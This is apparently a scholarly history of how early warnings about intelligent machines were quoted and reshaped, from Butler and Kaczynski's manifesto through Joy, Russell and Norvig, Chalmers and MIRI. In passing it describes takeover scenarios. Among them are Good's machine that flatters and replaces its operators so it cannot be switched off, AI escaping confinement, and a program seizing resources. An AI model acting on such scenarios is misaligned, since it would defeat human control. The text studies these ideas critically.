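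Much of the book's outlook comes from Butler's later work. Lynn Margulis, the biologist who did most to revive the theory of symbiogenesis, reviewed the book in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998). She says Dyson built his story around Butler's long quarrel with Darwin, in which Butler held that living things help to direct their own evolution. That quarrel came after the letter. Dyson quotes Butler describing himself, when he first read *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand, as one of Darwin's "many enthusiastic admirers".

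Dyson also quotes widely from Butler's other writing. He takes Butler's account of how he came to think about living machines from *Unconscious Memory* (1880), in a 1924 collected edition. He also quotes an 1865 newspaper article in which Butler tells readers to bear in mind that he drinks a glass of hot whiskey late at night and is liable to prophetic moods at about that time. Dyson calls Butler "a satirist by trade", which alerts readers to the tone of the 1863 letter.

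One of the texts Dyson attributes to Butler, a letter signed "Lunaticus", may not be by Butler. In it, a supposed ally of the machines explains that they plan to let people develop them to the utmost and find themselves "enslaved unawares". The writer also looks forward to a day when a farmer in a back-country hut can hear his wool being sold in London. Dyson thinks the letter bears Butler's stamp "in style if not in name", but two sentences later he credits Butler with foreseeing the World Wide Web and doesn't mention the doubt about authorship. Margulis then presents the letter as Butler's without qualification.

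Reviewers also changed the 1863 letter when they quoted it. Salon prints the passage in which Butler says that people are becoming subservient to machines and that more men are "daily bound down as slaves to tend them". The Los Angeles Times omits the clause about slaves and marks the gap with an ellipsis. Margulis omits it without marking the gap, and she changes "vast development of the mechanical world" to "development of the vast mechanical world". Moving the word hardly matters, but without the clause about slaves, the passage is milder and describes only people who depend on machines and work hard to improve them.

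### Dyson's sources, and the gap at Good and Wiener

Paul Baran, an engineer who had worked on computer networks at the RAND Corporation and who appears in the book, praised Dyson's handling of sources in a review he sent to the publisher. The review, which circulated by email in May 1997, says that Dyson quotes by page number, often from originals and not only from recent anthologies, and that he got right everything that Baran knew about at first hand. Texas A&M University's library catalogue lists 33 pages of references in a book of 286 pages. Dyson is equally careful in the extract on Edge. When he quotes the Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky, who named symbiogenesis, he states in a note that he took the words from a later history of the theory.

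The original sources are harder to find from the web extract because its note numbers no longer match the notes. The number after a remark by Julian Bigelow, the Institute's chief engineer, leads to a book by Freeman Dyson, and the source for the remark is in the next note. Anyone who copied the reference without checking would have passed on an error that is not in George Dyson's research.

Butler and Turing are both prominent in the book. Goodreads credits Dyson with a sentence saying that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but it comes from a 1947 lecture by Turing. A search found no extract or review in which Dyson quotes Turing's remark about machines taking control, Good's passage on the last invention, or Wiener's on purposes. Neither Good nor Wiener is among the twenty figures from the book that Suber names, though they may still appear in it. Bigelow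 had worked with Wiener during the war, and Good was among the code-breakers whose work Dyson describes, so Wiener or Good could easily appear as a colleague rather than as someone who gave an early warning about machines.

It therefore remains unclear whether Dyson's book was the first to treat all four authors. The search found no earlier book that does, including those by Clarke and Winner. Even if all four names are in Dyson's index, he presents Hobbes, Leibniz and Barricelli, among others, as ancestors of the global mind, and he did not choose these ancestors because they feared machines.

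### What later writers took

Later writers could take three things from Dyson without adopting his thesis. He traced a lineage that began two hundred years before Butler's letter, and he gave a reference for the letter, which had lain in a colonial newspaper. He also made easily quoted pairings of old and new, such as Butler and the World Wide Web.

Several later writers cite or credit Dyson. *The Kingdom of Machines*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, says that many people who have heard of Butler and *Erewhon* probably did so through Dyson's "amazing little book". The Rough Type blogger admits to learning of Butler's letter the same way, and Osborne's history entry cites pages from Dyson's book. Bill Joy quotes Dyson's line about nature and the machines in his *Wired* essay of 2000.

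Resemblance alone is much weaker evidence that a writer read Dyson. A writer who puts Butler beside Turing may have read Dyson, but may equally have followed Turing's own reference to *Erewhon*. Copied details can sometimes show which. Dyson and Margulis both call the newspaper the "Canterbury Press", but The Press appeared in the province of Canterbury, so anyone might add the name. The "Lunaticus" letter is a better test because it does not carry Butler's name and few people would find it by chance. A writer who quotes it as Butler's has probably read Dyson, or someone else who had read him.

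## How a passage by Kaczynski reached Bill Joy's Wired essay

Joy quotes Dyson in a few lines, but he gives more than five hundred words of his *Wired* essay to a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. Between 1978 and 1995, according to the paper *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 by posting bombs to scientists and leaders in the technology industries. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems when his essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", came out in April 2000. He acknowledges in it that he found the passage in a book by Kurzweil and is quoting it from there.

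### The argument in the manifesto

Kaczynski sent *Industrial Society and Its Future*, usually called the Unabomber manifesto, to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* under the initials FC, for Freedom Club. He said that he would step up the killings unless they published the 35,000-word text, which appeared on 19 September 1995. Joy later printed the paragraphs that Kaczynski had numbered 172 to 174.

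Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Large systems of machines then do all the work, and either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control of them.

If the machines decide for themselves, Kaczynski writes, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race will be at their mercy. He expects people to lose control gradually, without deliberately handing over power and without machines seizing it. As society grows more complicated and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and the machines are in effective control. People depend on them so heavily by then that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

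Kaczynski thinks that if people keep control of the machines, ordinary people will own cars and personal computers, but only a tiny elite will control the large systems. The elite will no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after people, give them hobbies and treat the dissatisfied, but Kaczynski thinks people living like this would have the status of domestic animals.

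Kaczynski's argument assumes less than Good's. It doesn't require machines that design better machines or have goals, and each decision to rely on them can be sensible on its own. He also answers Turing's idea of switching off the power at strategic moments, although nothing suggests that he had Turing's radio talk in mind. The argument is weakest in its step from dependence to control. A city depends on its water supply without being governed by it, so the argument works only if people lose the ability to judge the machines' decisions as well as the ability to do without them.

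Butler wrote about dependence on machines much earlier. A fictional scholar in his *Erewhon* says that people's minds owe so much to machines that destroying all of them is out of the question, and that machines "serve that they may rule". He therefore proposes destroying as many as people can spare. Kaczynski rejects such a compromise. In a later paragraph, reproduced in The Washington Post's *Unabomber Special Report*, he argues that modern technology is one tightly organised system, so anybody who tries to keep some of it ends up keeping most of it.

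### Kurzweil's quotation and his reply

Kurzweil opens a section of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) called "The New Luddite Challenge" with the three paragraphs. He does not introduce them, and gives Kaczynski's name only after the last one, following a dash. He sets out the short epigraphs to his chapters in the same way, so he may not have planned a surprise. But few readers expect an epigraph of more than five hundred words, and Kaczynski writes as "we", meaning the supposed Freedom Club. A reader can easily take this "we" to be Kurzweil's.

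After the passage, Kurzweil turns to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He argues that automation removes jobs at the bottom of a "skill ladder" and creates better ones at the top. Between 1870 and 1998, the number of Americans with jobs rose from 12 million to 126 million, and their share of the civilian population rose from about a third to about two thirds. He accepts that this pattern cannot continue once the top of the ladder is beyond any human. People will then have to gain new abilities from their machines, which he describes as the species merging with its technology.

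This answers the old Luddites better than it answers Kaczynski, whose passage is mainly about who makes the decisions. Merging might prevent machines from controlling people, since there would be no clear line between the two. It wouldn't prevent an elite from controlling everyone else unless almost everybody merged on similar terms, and Kurzweil's forecasts suggest that they won't. For 2009 he predicts an underclass "politically neutralized through public assistance", which resembles Kaczynski's scenario of soft-hearted liberals looking after people they no longer need. For 2099 he predicts that people without neural implants will be unable to hold a meaningful conversation with those who have them. Kurzweil presents these as features of a prosperous future and does not connect them with the passage he has quoted.

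Kurzweil is more candid in the dialogue that ends the chapter, where he talks with Molly, an imaginary reader who argues with him throughout the book. She asks whether people already depend on machines as Kaczynski describes. He says they do, but that machines are not yet intelligent enough for the rest of Kaczynski's scenario to follow. When she objects that quoting a murderer discredits the Luddites, he calls the objection legitimate but defends the quotation as an example of violent opposition to technology. He then admits that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

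Kurzweil quotes another part of the manifesto, in which Kaczynski argues that nobody can keep modern medicine without the chemistry, computing and wealthy economy that support it. Kurzweil accepts this too. He disagrees with Kaczynski's judgement that the bad parts of technology outweigh the good, and with his proposal to return to nature, because he thinks too little nature is left. He believes the gains are worth the risks but says he cannot easily demonstrate this. Kurzweil's book therefore brought the passage to new readers along with his view that Kaczynski's reasoning was largely sound.

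### Joy's essay

Joy writes that he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at a technology conference where both had spoken. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book. Joy says that one passage, a "dystopian scenario", troubled him most, and he prints all three paragraphs of it. He identifies the author as the Unabomber only after the passage, and notes that readers of the book also don't learn this until they turn the page.

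Joy immediately condemns Kaczynski. He gives the number of people Kaczynski killed and says that one of the bombs gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. He says that he could easily have been the next target, and that "Kaczynski's actions were murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". But he thinks that calling Kaczynski a Luddite does not answer the argument. He sees some merit in the reasoning of "this single passage", though he does not endorse the manifesto.

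Joy treats the passage as a case of unintended consequences, a familiar problem for engineers, and compares it with the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria. He showed friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watched their reactions when they found out who had written it. He also took his worry to Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy, who was not at peace with the risks, was surprised that Hillis seemed to be. The reply offers little comfort, since Kaczynski expects people to lose control through just this kind of gradual change.

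At about the same time, Joy read *Robot* by Moravec, whose earlier book had supplied Vinge with figures. Joy quotes a passage about the land bridge that joined North and South America. Placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expects superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, where competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy also quotes the next lines, in which Moravec says that governments could tax the robots and support people in style, perhaps for a long while. Joy quotes Moravec fairly but calls the result "a textbook dystopia", while Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs.

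Joy calls Dyson's book a history of such ideas and introduces its line about nature being on the side of the machines with the verb "warns." He adds that Moravec agrees. Joy quotes the line exactly, but "warns" turns it into a prediction of defeat, though Dyson was undecided about the outcome.

Joy's argument does not draw on Butler, Turing, Wiener or Good. He quotes George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, which is named after Butler's letter and discusses Turing at length, but only for a sentence of Dyson's own. The earlier scientists he draws on are the physicists who built the atomic bomb, because he wants engineers to take responsibility for their inventions before it is too late. His essay therefore treats the danger of intelligent machines as part of the history of weapons.

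### What changed between the three texts

The wording of the three paragraphs barely changes. Kurzweil removes the paragraph numbers, and Joy follows him. Joy also prints Kurzweil's section title, "The New Luddite Challenge", above the quotation. The title is not in the manifesto, so it would show that Joy took the text from Kurzweil even if he had not said so. It is an odd label, because Kaczynski's three paragraphs describe what happens if nobody breaks the machines and do not mention breaking them.

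Kurzweil and Joy quote the passage without the text that surrounded it in the manifesto. The quotation begins with "First" because Kaczynski goes on to consider a second possibility, in which scientists fail to build intelligent machines. Kurzweil and Joy leave that part out. In the text published by The Washington Post, Kaczynski argues that this future would be bad too. People would still have jobs, but the system would engineer them to be docile, and their work would make them increasingly like "cells of a giant organism". Kaczynski feared in people the docility that Good wanted in a machine. His picture of people as cells also resembles Dyson's remark about single-celled organisms, which Dyson made with far less horror.

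Three paragraphs after the quotation ends, Kaczynski adds that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities" and are only the outcomes that seem to him most likely. Leaving out this qualification does not badly distort his view, because the quoted passage uses "might" and "may" often enough to show that he is speculating. In the same paragraph as the qualification, he predicts that genetic engineering, once begun, will probably continue until it has utterly transformed people and other organisms. Genetic engineering is one of the three technologies that Joy warns about, so the part that Kurzweil left out is almost as relevant to Joy's essay as the part he kept.

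The most serious loss is Kaczynski's conclusion, which comes a little later. Paragraph 179 of the manifesto reads, "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." He then sets out a strategy for a worldwide revolution against industry, which "may or may not involve physical violence". The machine passage is one of his reasons for wanting this revolution. Kurzweil tells his readers that Kaczynski wants to abandon technology, but only after a discussion of jobs and wages. Joy reprints the passage without Kurzweil's reply and uses it to open his case for giving up certain lines of research. Both have good reason to separate the argument from the revolution, but a reader who knows only the three paragraphs will think that Kaczynski, who believed reform was impossible, was describing a danger that better planning could prevent.

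Kurzweil and Joy also quote the passage without Kaczynski's definition of "the power process". The passage says that people in the care of the elite will have to lose their need for it. Earlier in the manifesto, Kaczynski explains this as a need to have goals that take effort, and to reach at least some of them by one's own efforts. Without the definition, he seems to say that people want power over others, when he mostly means that they want to provide for themselves.

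Joy's own words were later treated worse. The publisher's note in Kaczynski's collection *Technological Slavery* says that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy had expressed their regard for his work, and quotes Joy as evidence. It goes straight from Joy's sentence about being the next target to "He is clearly a Luddite". The sentence between them, which calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, is left out without any mark. Joy saw merit in the reasoning of "this single passage", but the note changes this to the reasoning "in [Kaczynski's writing]". The brackets show that the wording was changed, but not that the change turned a remark about three paragraphs into praise for everything Kaczynski had written. The note ends by joining these sentences to Joy's account of showing the passage to his friends, which comes from further on in his essay.

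### Why the passage stayed outside the standard lineage

Joy's essay was the cover story. *Manifest Technology* (Dixon 2000), a newspaper article written six months later, calls it controversial and presents it as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral side of their work. By then, Joy's critics had moved on from Kaczynski's argument. Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*, describing Joy's subject as the danger of self-replicating technologies. An editor's introduction to the reply sums up the dispute as whether to give up such research or regulate it. Neither side needed Kaczynski's passage, which doesn't mention machines that copy themselves.

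Kaczynski's passage is also awkward to reuse. Good's argument takes about ninety words, and writers can quote it whole or reduce it to "the last invention". Kaczynski's takes more than five hundred, and shortening it loses either the drift into dependence on machines or the elite that controls them. Kaczynski gave what he feared no name like Good's "intelligence explosion". And he wrote in 1995, two years after Vinge's essay, so writers cannot use his passage to show that the fear of machines is old.

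Kaczynski's reputation makes these difficulties worse. Writers put Turing's name first because it gives weight to his remark about machines taking control. Joy had to withhold Kaczynski's name until readers had judged the argument, and then devote a paragraph to condemning him. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, later did much the same with a quotation quiz whose answer was Kaczynski. A writer who names him has to explain the choice, so the passage is of little use at the head of a chapter.

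There is also a moral objection to quoting the manifesto. Newspapers printed it because Kaczynski threatened to go on killing, so anyone who quotes it helps his method work. Kurzweil has Molly raise a form of this objection, and he answers that terrorism, unfortunately, is effective. In the manifesto, Kaczynski recommends first winning over a core of intelligent and thoughtful people, because they will influence others. Kurzweil and Joy were such people, and both quoted him, though neither accepted his conclusion.

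Readers who place Kaczynski in a tradition usually choose a different one from that of Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good. The Roots of Progress groups him with Herbert Marcuse and Jacques Ellul, critics of technological society whom Winner had already discussed in 1977. It also endorses the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that Kaczynski's basic premise, that technology takes away freedom, is false. This dispute is about industrial life in general and doesn't depend on intelligent machines, which most of the manifesto doesn't discuss.

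Kaczynski would not have wanted to be grouped with the AI writers either. In *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), a chapter of a later book, he attacks people who treat speculation about future technology as near certainty and expect a kind of utopia within a few decades. He cites Kurzweil to show how grandiose their fantasies can be.

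## How a textbook and academic papers took up Good's argument, 1995 to 2013

Good's passage appeared in a university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. The book was first published in 1995, with new editions in 2003, 2010 and 2020. In the same period, philosophers and AI-risk researchers reworked Good's argument into a form that academics could cite and dispute.

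### Four editions of a textbook

The textbook has a very large audience. In *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who became director of the Singularity Institute later that year, reported that 1200 universities used it and that it was the 25th most-cited publication in computer science. It had risen to 22nd by the time of *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the same institute under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Russell and Norvig mention a list of over 1400 schools that have used the book in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

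These figures don't show how many students read about the risks. The third edition discusses them mainly in chapter 26 of 27, which is on philosophy. Russell and Norvig allow about a week of lectures per chapter, so a one-semester course has to skip many chapters, and a teacher short of time would probably drop philosophy before search or machine learning.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that the last section of the 1995 textbook was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" and that it pointed to possible good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he remembers the picture in 1994 as fairly balanced, with enormous benefits on one side and mass unemployment and the question of control on the other.

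Two paragraphs on the slides of a later talk, Russell's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, probably come from an early edition of the textbook, since they discuss the same question and use "our", as joint authors would. Neither mentions Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good or Vinge. The only predictions are from Moravec and another computer scientist, Edward Fredkin. Fredkin had suggested that once people had created beings of higher intelligence, their own preservation might seem less important. The comment on this is "Something to think about, anyway." If these paragraphs are typical, the textbook first presented human extinction through the views of people who were fairly relaxed about it.

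The other paragraph retells a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which the hero confuses a panel of literary theorists with a question. On the slide the question is "What if you were right?", and in *Human Compatible* it is "What follows if everyone agrees with you?" At least one of these is not Lodge's wording, so even a careful writer can change a favourite quotation between uses.

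Good's paragraph seems to have entered Russell and Norvig's textbook with the second edition, in 2003, in a new section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, alongside Vinge's 1993 prediction. The third edition came out in December 2009, dated 2010, and Muehlhauser transcribed much of its material on the subject. The edition mentions the singularity on page 12. On page 27 Russell and Norvig say that making sure an AI is friendly is also a concern, and they cite 2008 papers by Yudkowsky and by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. Section 26.3 lists six risks. It gives a paragraph or two to each of the first five, such as lost jobs and too much leisure, and three and a half pages to the sixth, that success might mean the end of the human race.

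In those pages Russell and Norvig ask whether AI is riskier than ordinary software, and they describe three ways it could go wrong. A system may misread the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. It may have the wrong goal, as when a machine told to minimise human suffering kills everybody because people always find a way to suffer. Or its learning may lead to behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this third risk the most serious and the only one unique to AI, and they quote Good when discussing it.

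Russell and Norvig quote Good's whole paragraph, from the definition of the ultraintelligent machine to the proviso that the machine be docile, and cite his 1965 monograph directly. They add that Vinge called the intelligence explosion the technological singularity. Vinge's essay also kept the proviso, so they may have found Good through Vinge, though mentioning the two together does not prove it. They change the use of the passage a little, since Good was writing about machines that design better machines and they present him as an authority on machines that learn. The proviso suits their purpose well, because a system that has learned unintended behaviour may no longer be docile.

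Muehlhauser's outline of the rest of the section includes Moravec, Kurzweil, Asimov's laws of robotics, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Marvin Minsky. Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might seize the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. The outline omits Butler and Wiener, as well as Turing's remark about machines taking control.

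In his post, Muehlhauser ran the textbook's sentence about Vinge straight on from Good's last sentence, so that it looked like part of the quotation. One commenter checked Good's article and reported that the sentence was not there, and another pointed out that Good could not have been quoting Vinge. The textbook's quotation included Good's proviso, which surprised a reader who had apparently never noticed it before. The reader found it missing from Wikipedia and from the overview page of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that relied most on Good.

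MIRI's 2013 post repeats the same extract, evidently copied from the 2011 post. MIRI corrected two typing errors from that post but kept the extra "be" in "there would then be unquestionably be". The extra word may be Muehlhauser's or the textbook's.

Russell and Norvig were less exact about Yudkowsky. They write that he sees the challenge as one of mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested agents to a good result, under "a system of checks and balances". A commenter on the 2011 post objected that Yudkowsky does not see the challenge that way. Someone replied that beginners need simple language, and the first commenter answered that an earlier chapter of the textbook spends five pages explaining mechanism design. The objection is fair because Yudkowsky's chapter is mainly about how to choose the motives of a single very powerful system.

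Forum readers cared more that the textbook mentioned the subject at all. One wrote that Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI built to be safe and kind to people, had just received "a huge increase in legitimacy". MIRI said it was happy to see its work get such mainstream academic exposure.

Russell went further than the textbook. He says that by 2010 the people worried about superhuman AI were mostly outsiders, and that by 2013 he was convinced the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important question facing humanity. That year he organised a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. On his slides there for *The Future of AI*, he quoted Good's sentence about the last invention without the proviso that his own textbook had included. He left the proviso out again on the slides for his later talk, and the next slide has an ellipsis where it should be.

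The fourth edition discusses the danger in chapter 1. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, notes that Russell and Norvig now write about the danger in their own voice, whereas the third edition surveyed the views of Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The post misspells Wiener as "Weiner" and quotes Turing as saying "It seems probably".

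In this opening chapter, Russell and Norvig turn from Good and Vinge to Turing, Butler and Wiener. They quote Turing on machines that outstrip us and take control, keep his reference to *Erewhon*, and say that he was drawing on Butler's ideas of 1863. Butler's newspaper letter dates from that year, but *Erewhon*, the novel Turing names, is from 1872. Russell and Norvig cite Turing's talk as "Turing (1996)", after a much later printing, and explain that he gave it in Manchester in 1951. A footnote cites an earlier warning by Richard Thornton, an editor who worried in 1847 that calculating machines might learn to mend their own defects.

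They quote Wiener on the purpose put into the machine and keep his condition that we cannot interfere with its operation, but they replace his reason, the machine's speed, with an ellipsis. They also print "interfere effectively" where Wiener had "efficiently interfere". The change hardly affects the meaning, but it would help identify anyone who copied the sentence from the textbook.

Russell and Norvig quote Wiener's advice to make sure that the purpose put into a machine is right, but they disagree with it. They would put in no definite purpose and build machines that try to achieve what people want while accounting for their own uncertainty about what that is. In a later chapter they show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off only if it is uncertain about their objective. Their quotation of Wiener therefore introduces a technical programme, unlike most later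 ones.

For most of its history, the textbook taught students about Good and Vinge. It added Butler, Turing's warning and Wiener a year after Russell had discussed all four early authors in his own book on the problem, *Human Compatible*, so the textbook did not create the standard lineage.

### Chalmers numbers the steps

Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He begins with Good's paragraph and then asks what it assumes. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His main version of the argument runs as follows:

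1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and active prevention. Because the argument allows for defeaters, a worldwide ban on the research would not refute it.

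For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that we will probably make AI by an extendible method, one that gives better results when people improve it, such as better hardware or learning algorithms. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it more efficiently does not make cleverer children. Copying a brain exactly might not be extendible either.

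Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its third premise. To support it, he needs each rise in intelligence to bring a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more capable. After fifty generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first. Good's paragraph describes only machines that design better machines, which fits both series. He writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on which series is closer to the truth.

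John Storrs Hall had examined the same gap three years earlier in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He starts from Turing's idea of educating a "child machine", the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which had listed self-improvement among the problems to study, and von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. He points out that people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine could improve without limit. Chimpanzees, for example, learn but will never create a chimpanzee-level AI. Researchers had coined the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a program could improve itself indefinitely, after decades in which such programs, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, started well and then stalled.

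Hall nevertheless takes the other side. The argument he finds most compelling is that the scientific community, unlike any individual scientist, seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole community. This is a good reason to think that there is no fixed ceiling, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden explosion, because science took centuries and a great many people. Hall also calculates, though, that if computers went on improving at their usual rate, ten years after the first human-level AI the same program would run a thousand times as fast at the same cost, and could write a book in two or three hours. Chalmers, too, treats faster thinking as distinct from greater intelligence, though the two might happen together.

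Numbered premises are easier to cite than a quotation. Critics of Chalmers can deny premise 3 without first explaining how they read a whole paragraph, as critics of Good must. Supporters can also paraphrase the steps with less risk of dropping a qualification, since every line includes the phrase "absent defeaters". The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed more than two dozen responses to Chalmers, which he answered in 2012, whereas Good's monograph had led to no comparable exchange.

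Chalmers's four steps leave out the docility proviso because he concludes only that AI++ will exist, so anyone who cites only those steps gets the prediction without any advice on control. He discusses control later in the paper, including confining the machine in a simulated world from which nothing leaks out, but he doubts, much as Vinge did, that the confinement would last.

### Papers from the Singularity Institute

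Before Chalmers, the Singularity Institute's best-known academic publication was Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky cites Good for the intelligence explosion and explains it by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in the reactor caused about 1.0006 further fissions on average, so the reaction grew. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, researchers could make slow progress for years before a machine crossed a threshold and improved abruptly.

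The comparison shows how a small difference can matter, but not that AI has such a threshold or where it would be. Physicists could measure a pile's multiplication factor before they let it run, while nobody had a similar figure for machine intelligence.

Muehlhauser and his Singularity Institute colleague Anna Salamon wrote the survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) for readers new to the subject. In the introduction they say that others have discussed the question before them, and cite Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky, Solomonoff and Vinge in a single bracket that omits Butler and Wiener. Ray Solomonoff was a mathematician who worked on a general theory of prediction and attended the Dartmouth conference.

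Citing all six authors in one bracket makes it look as if they made the same point. Turing expected machines to surpass us but, unlike Good, did not describe machines that design their successors. Von Neumann wrote about automata that build more complex automata, which need not be more intelligent. A reader who looked up every source would find the differences, but few readers of a survey do that, and the next author can easily copy the whole bracket.

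Muehlhauser and Salamon also rely on Chalmers, which lets them answer two objections briefly. They argue in one sentence that an intelligence explosion does not require consciousness, or minds that can run on ordinary computers, and they cite Chalmers for the claim that objections on these points do not count against the possibility of an explosion.

Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), a MIRI technical report, treats Good's claim as a thesis that needs measuring. Yudkowsky identifies the main question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more mental work a machine can do each time it uses its mental work to improve its hardware or algorithms. He looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs, and discusses how people who disagree read that evidence. He proposes that each side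 write down the return curve it believes in and say which historical observations would rule it out.

Yudkowsky does not claim to have settled whether gains from self-improvement would hold steady or halve. He notes that many people have questioned the intelligence explosion that Good called unquestionable. Researchers had moved from repeating Good's paragraph to asking whether it was true, but the newer papers still began with it.

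### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser also tried to find out where the ideas had come from. On 31 March 2012 lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, as he called himself on LessWrong, published a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. He left out works concerned only with whether AI is possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, or with when it will arrive. He wrote that ideas like these had not appeared all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men" but had grown as they passed between people over many decades. The entries are:

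- 1863: Butler, for machines as a threat to humanity and for the proposal to destroy them.
- 1921: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, for robots that kill everybody except one man.
- 1947: Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, for machines that protect people from harm so thoroughly that they run every part of their lives.
- 1948–49: von Neumann, for automata that build others more complex than themselves.
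- 1951: Turing, for a possibly rapid move from machine intelligence to machine control.
- 1959: Good, for the intelligence explosion and the need to give machines the right aim.
- 1966: D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and a book by Cade, for an arms race that ends in a single supreme power.
- 1970: Good, for an association to study the subject and for the difficulty of switching such a machine off.
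- 1974: Julius Lukasiewicz, for the impossibility of predicting what follows.
- 1977: Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1*, for a program that spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death.
- 1982: Good, for building the machine before solving ethics and then asking it for the solution.
- 1988: Moravec, for the view that we need intelligent machines to survive other dangers.
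- 1993: Vinge, for the failure of physical confinement.

Good has three entries, more than anyone else. None is for his famous 1965 paragraph, which Muehlhauser gives only as a cross-reference because Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1959. Good wrote then that the outcome may be Utopia or extermination, and that the important thing will be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to Wiener's concern about purposes, and Good published it a year before Wiener's article in *Science*.

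In the 1970 entry Good answers people who think they could turn off the power. Turing had imagined doing so in a 1951 radio talk, though Good does not name anyone who held this view. Good writes that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". He concludes that people must watch its motivation, as they should with politicians. Writers who quote only the 1965 paragraph leave out Good's most concrete account of how people might lose control.

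The timeline has no entry for Wiener, perhaps because Muehlhauser lists only the first appearance of each idea and credits the danger of machines following instructions too literally to Williamson's story. But Wiener is also missing from that entry's list of related works, which includes Asimov, Minsky and Versenyi. Less than half an hour after publishing the timeline, Muehlhauser posted a long extract from Versenyi's 1974 paper as a comment. The extract opens with Wiener's "slave paradox", the difficulty of wanting a machine to be both independent and subservient. So Muehlhauser had seen Wiener mentioned in Versenyi's paper, but he did not add Wiener to the timeline.

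The extracts in Muehlhauser's timeline are often short. He stops Turing's sentence before the reference to *Erewhon*, and he presents Butler's satire as a worry and Moravec's hopeful book as an admission of danger. A commenter called Dmytry objected that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out clever people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of a sudden explosion before 1993, and Dmytry replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular. He was right that a list of warnings cannot show how common the worry was. Failed programs such as Eurisko are also evidence against easy self-improvement, even if their makers never mentioned Good.

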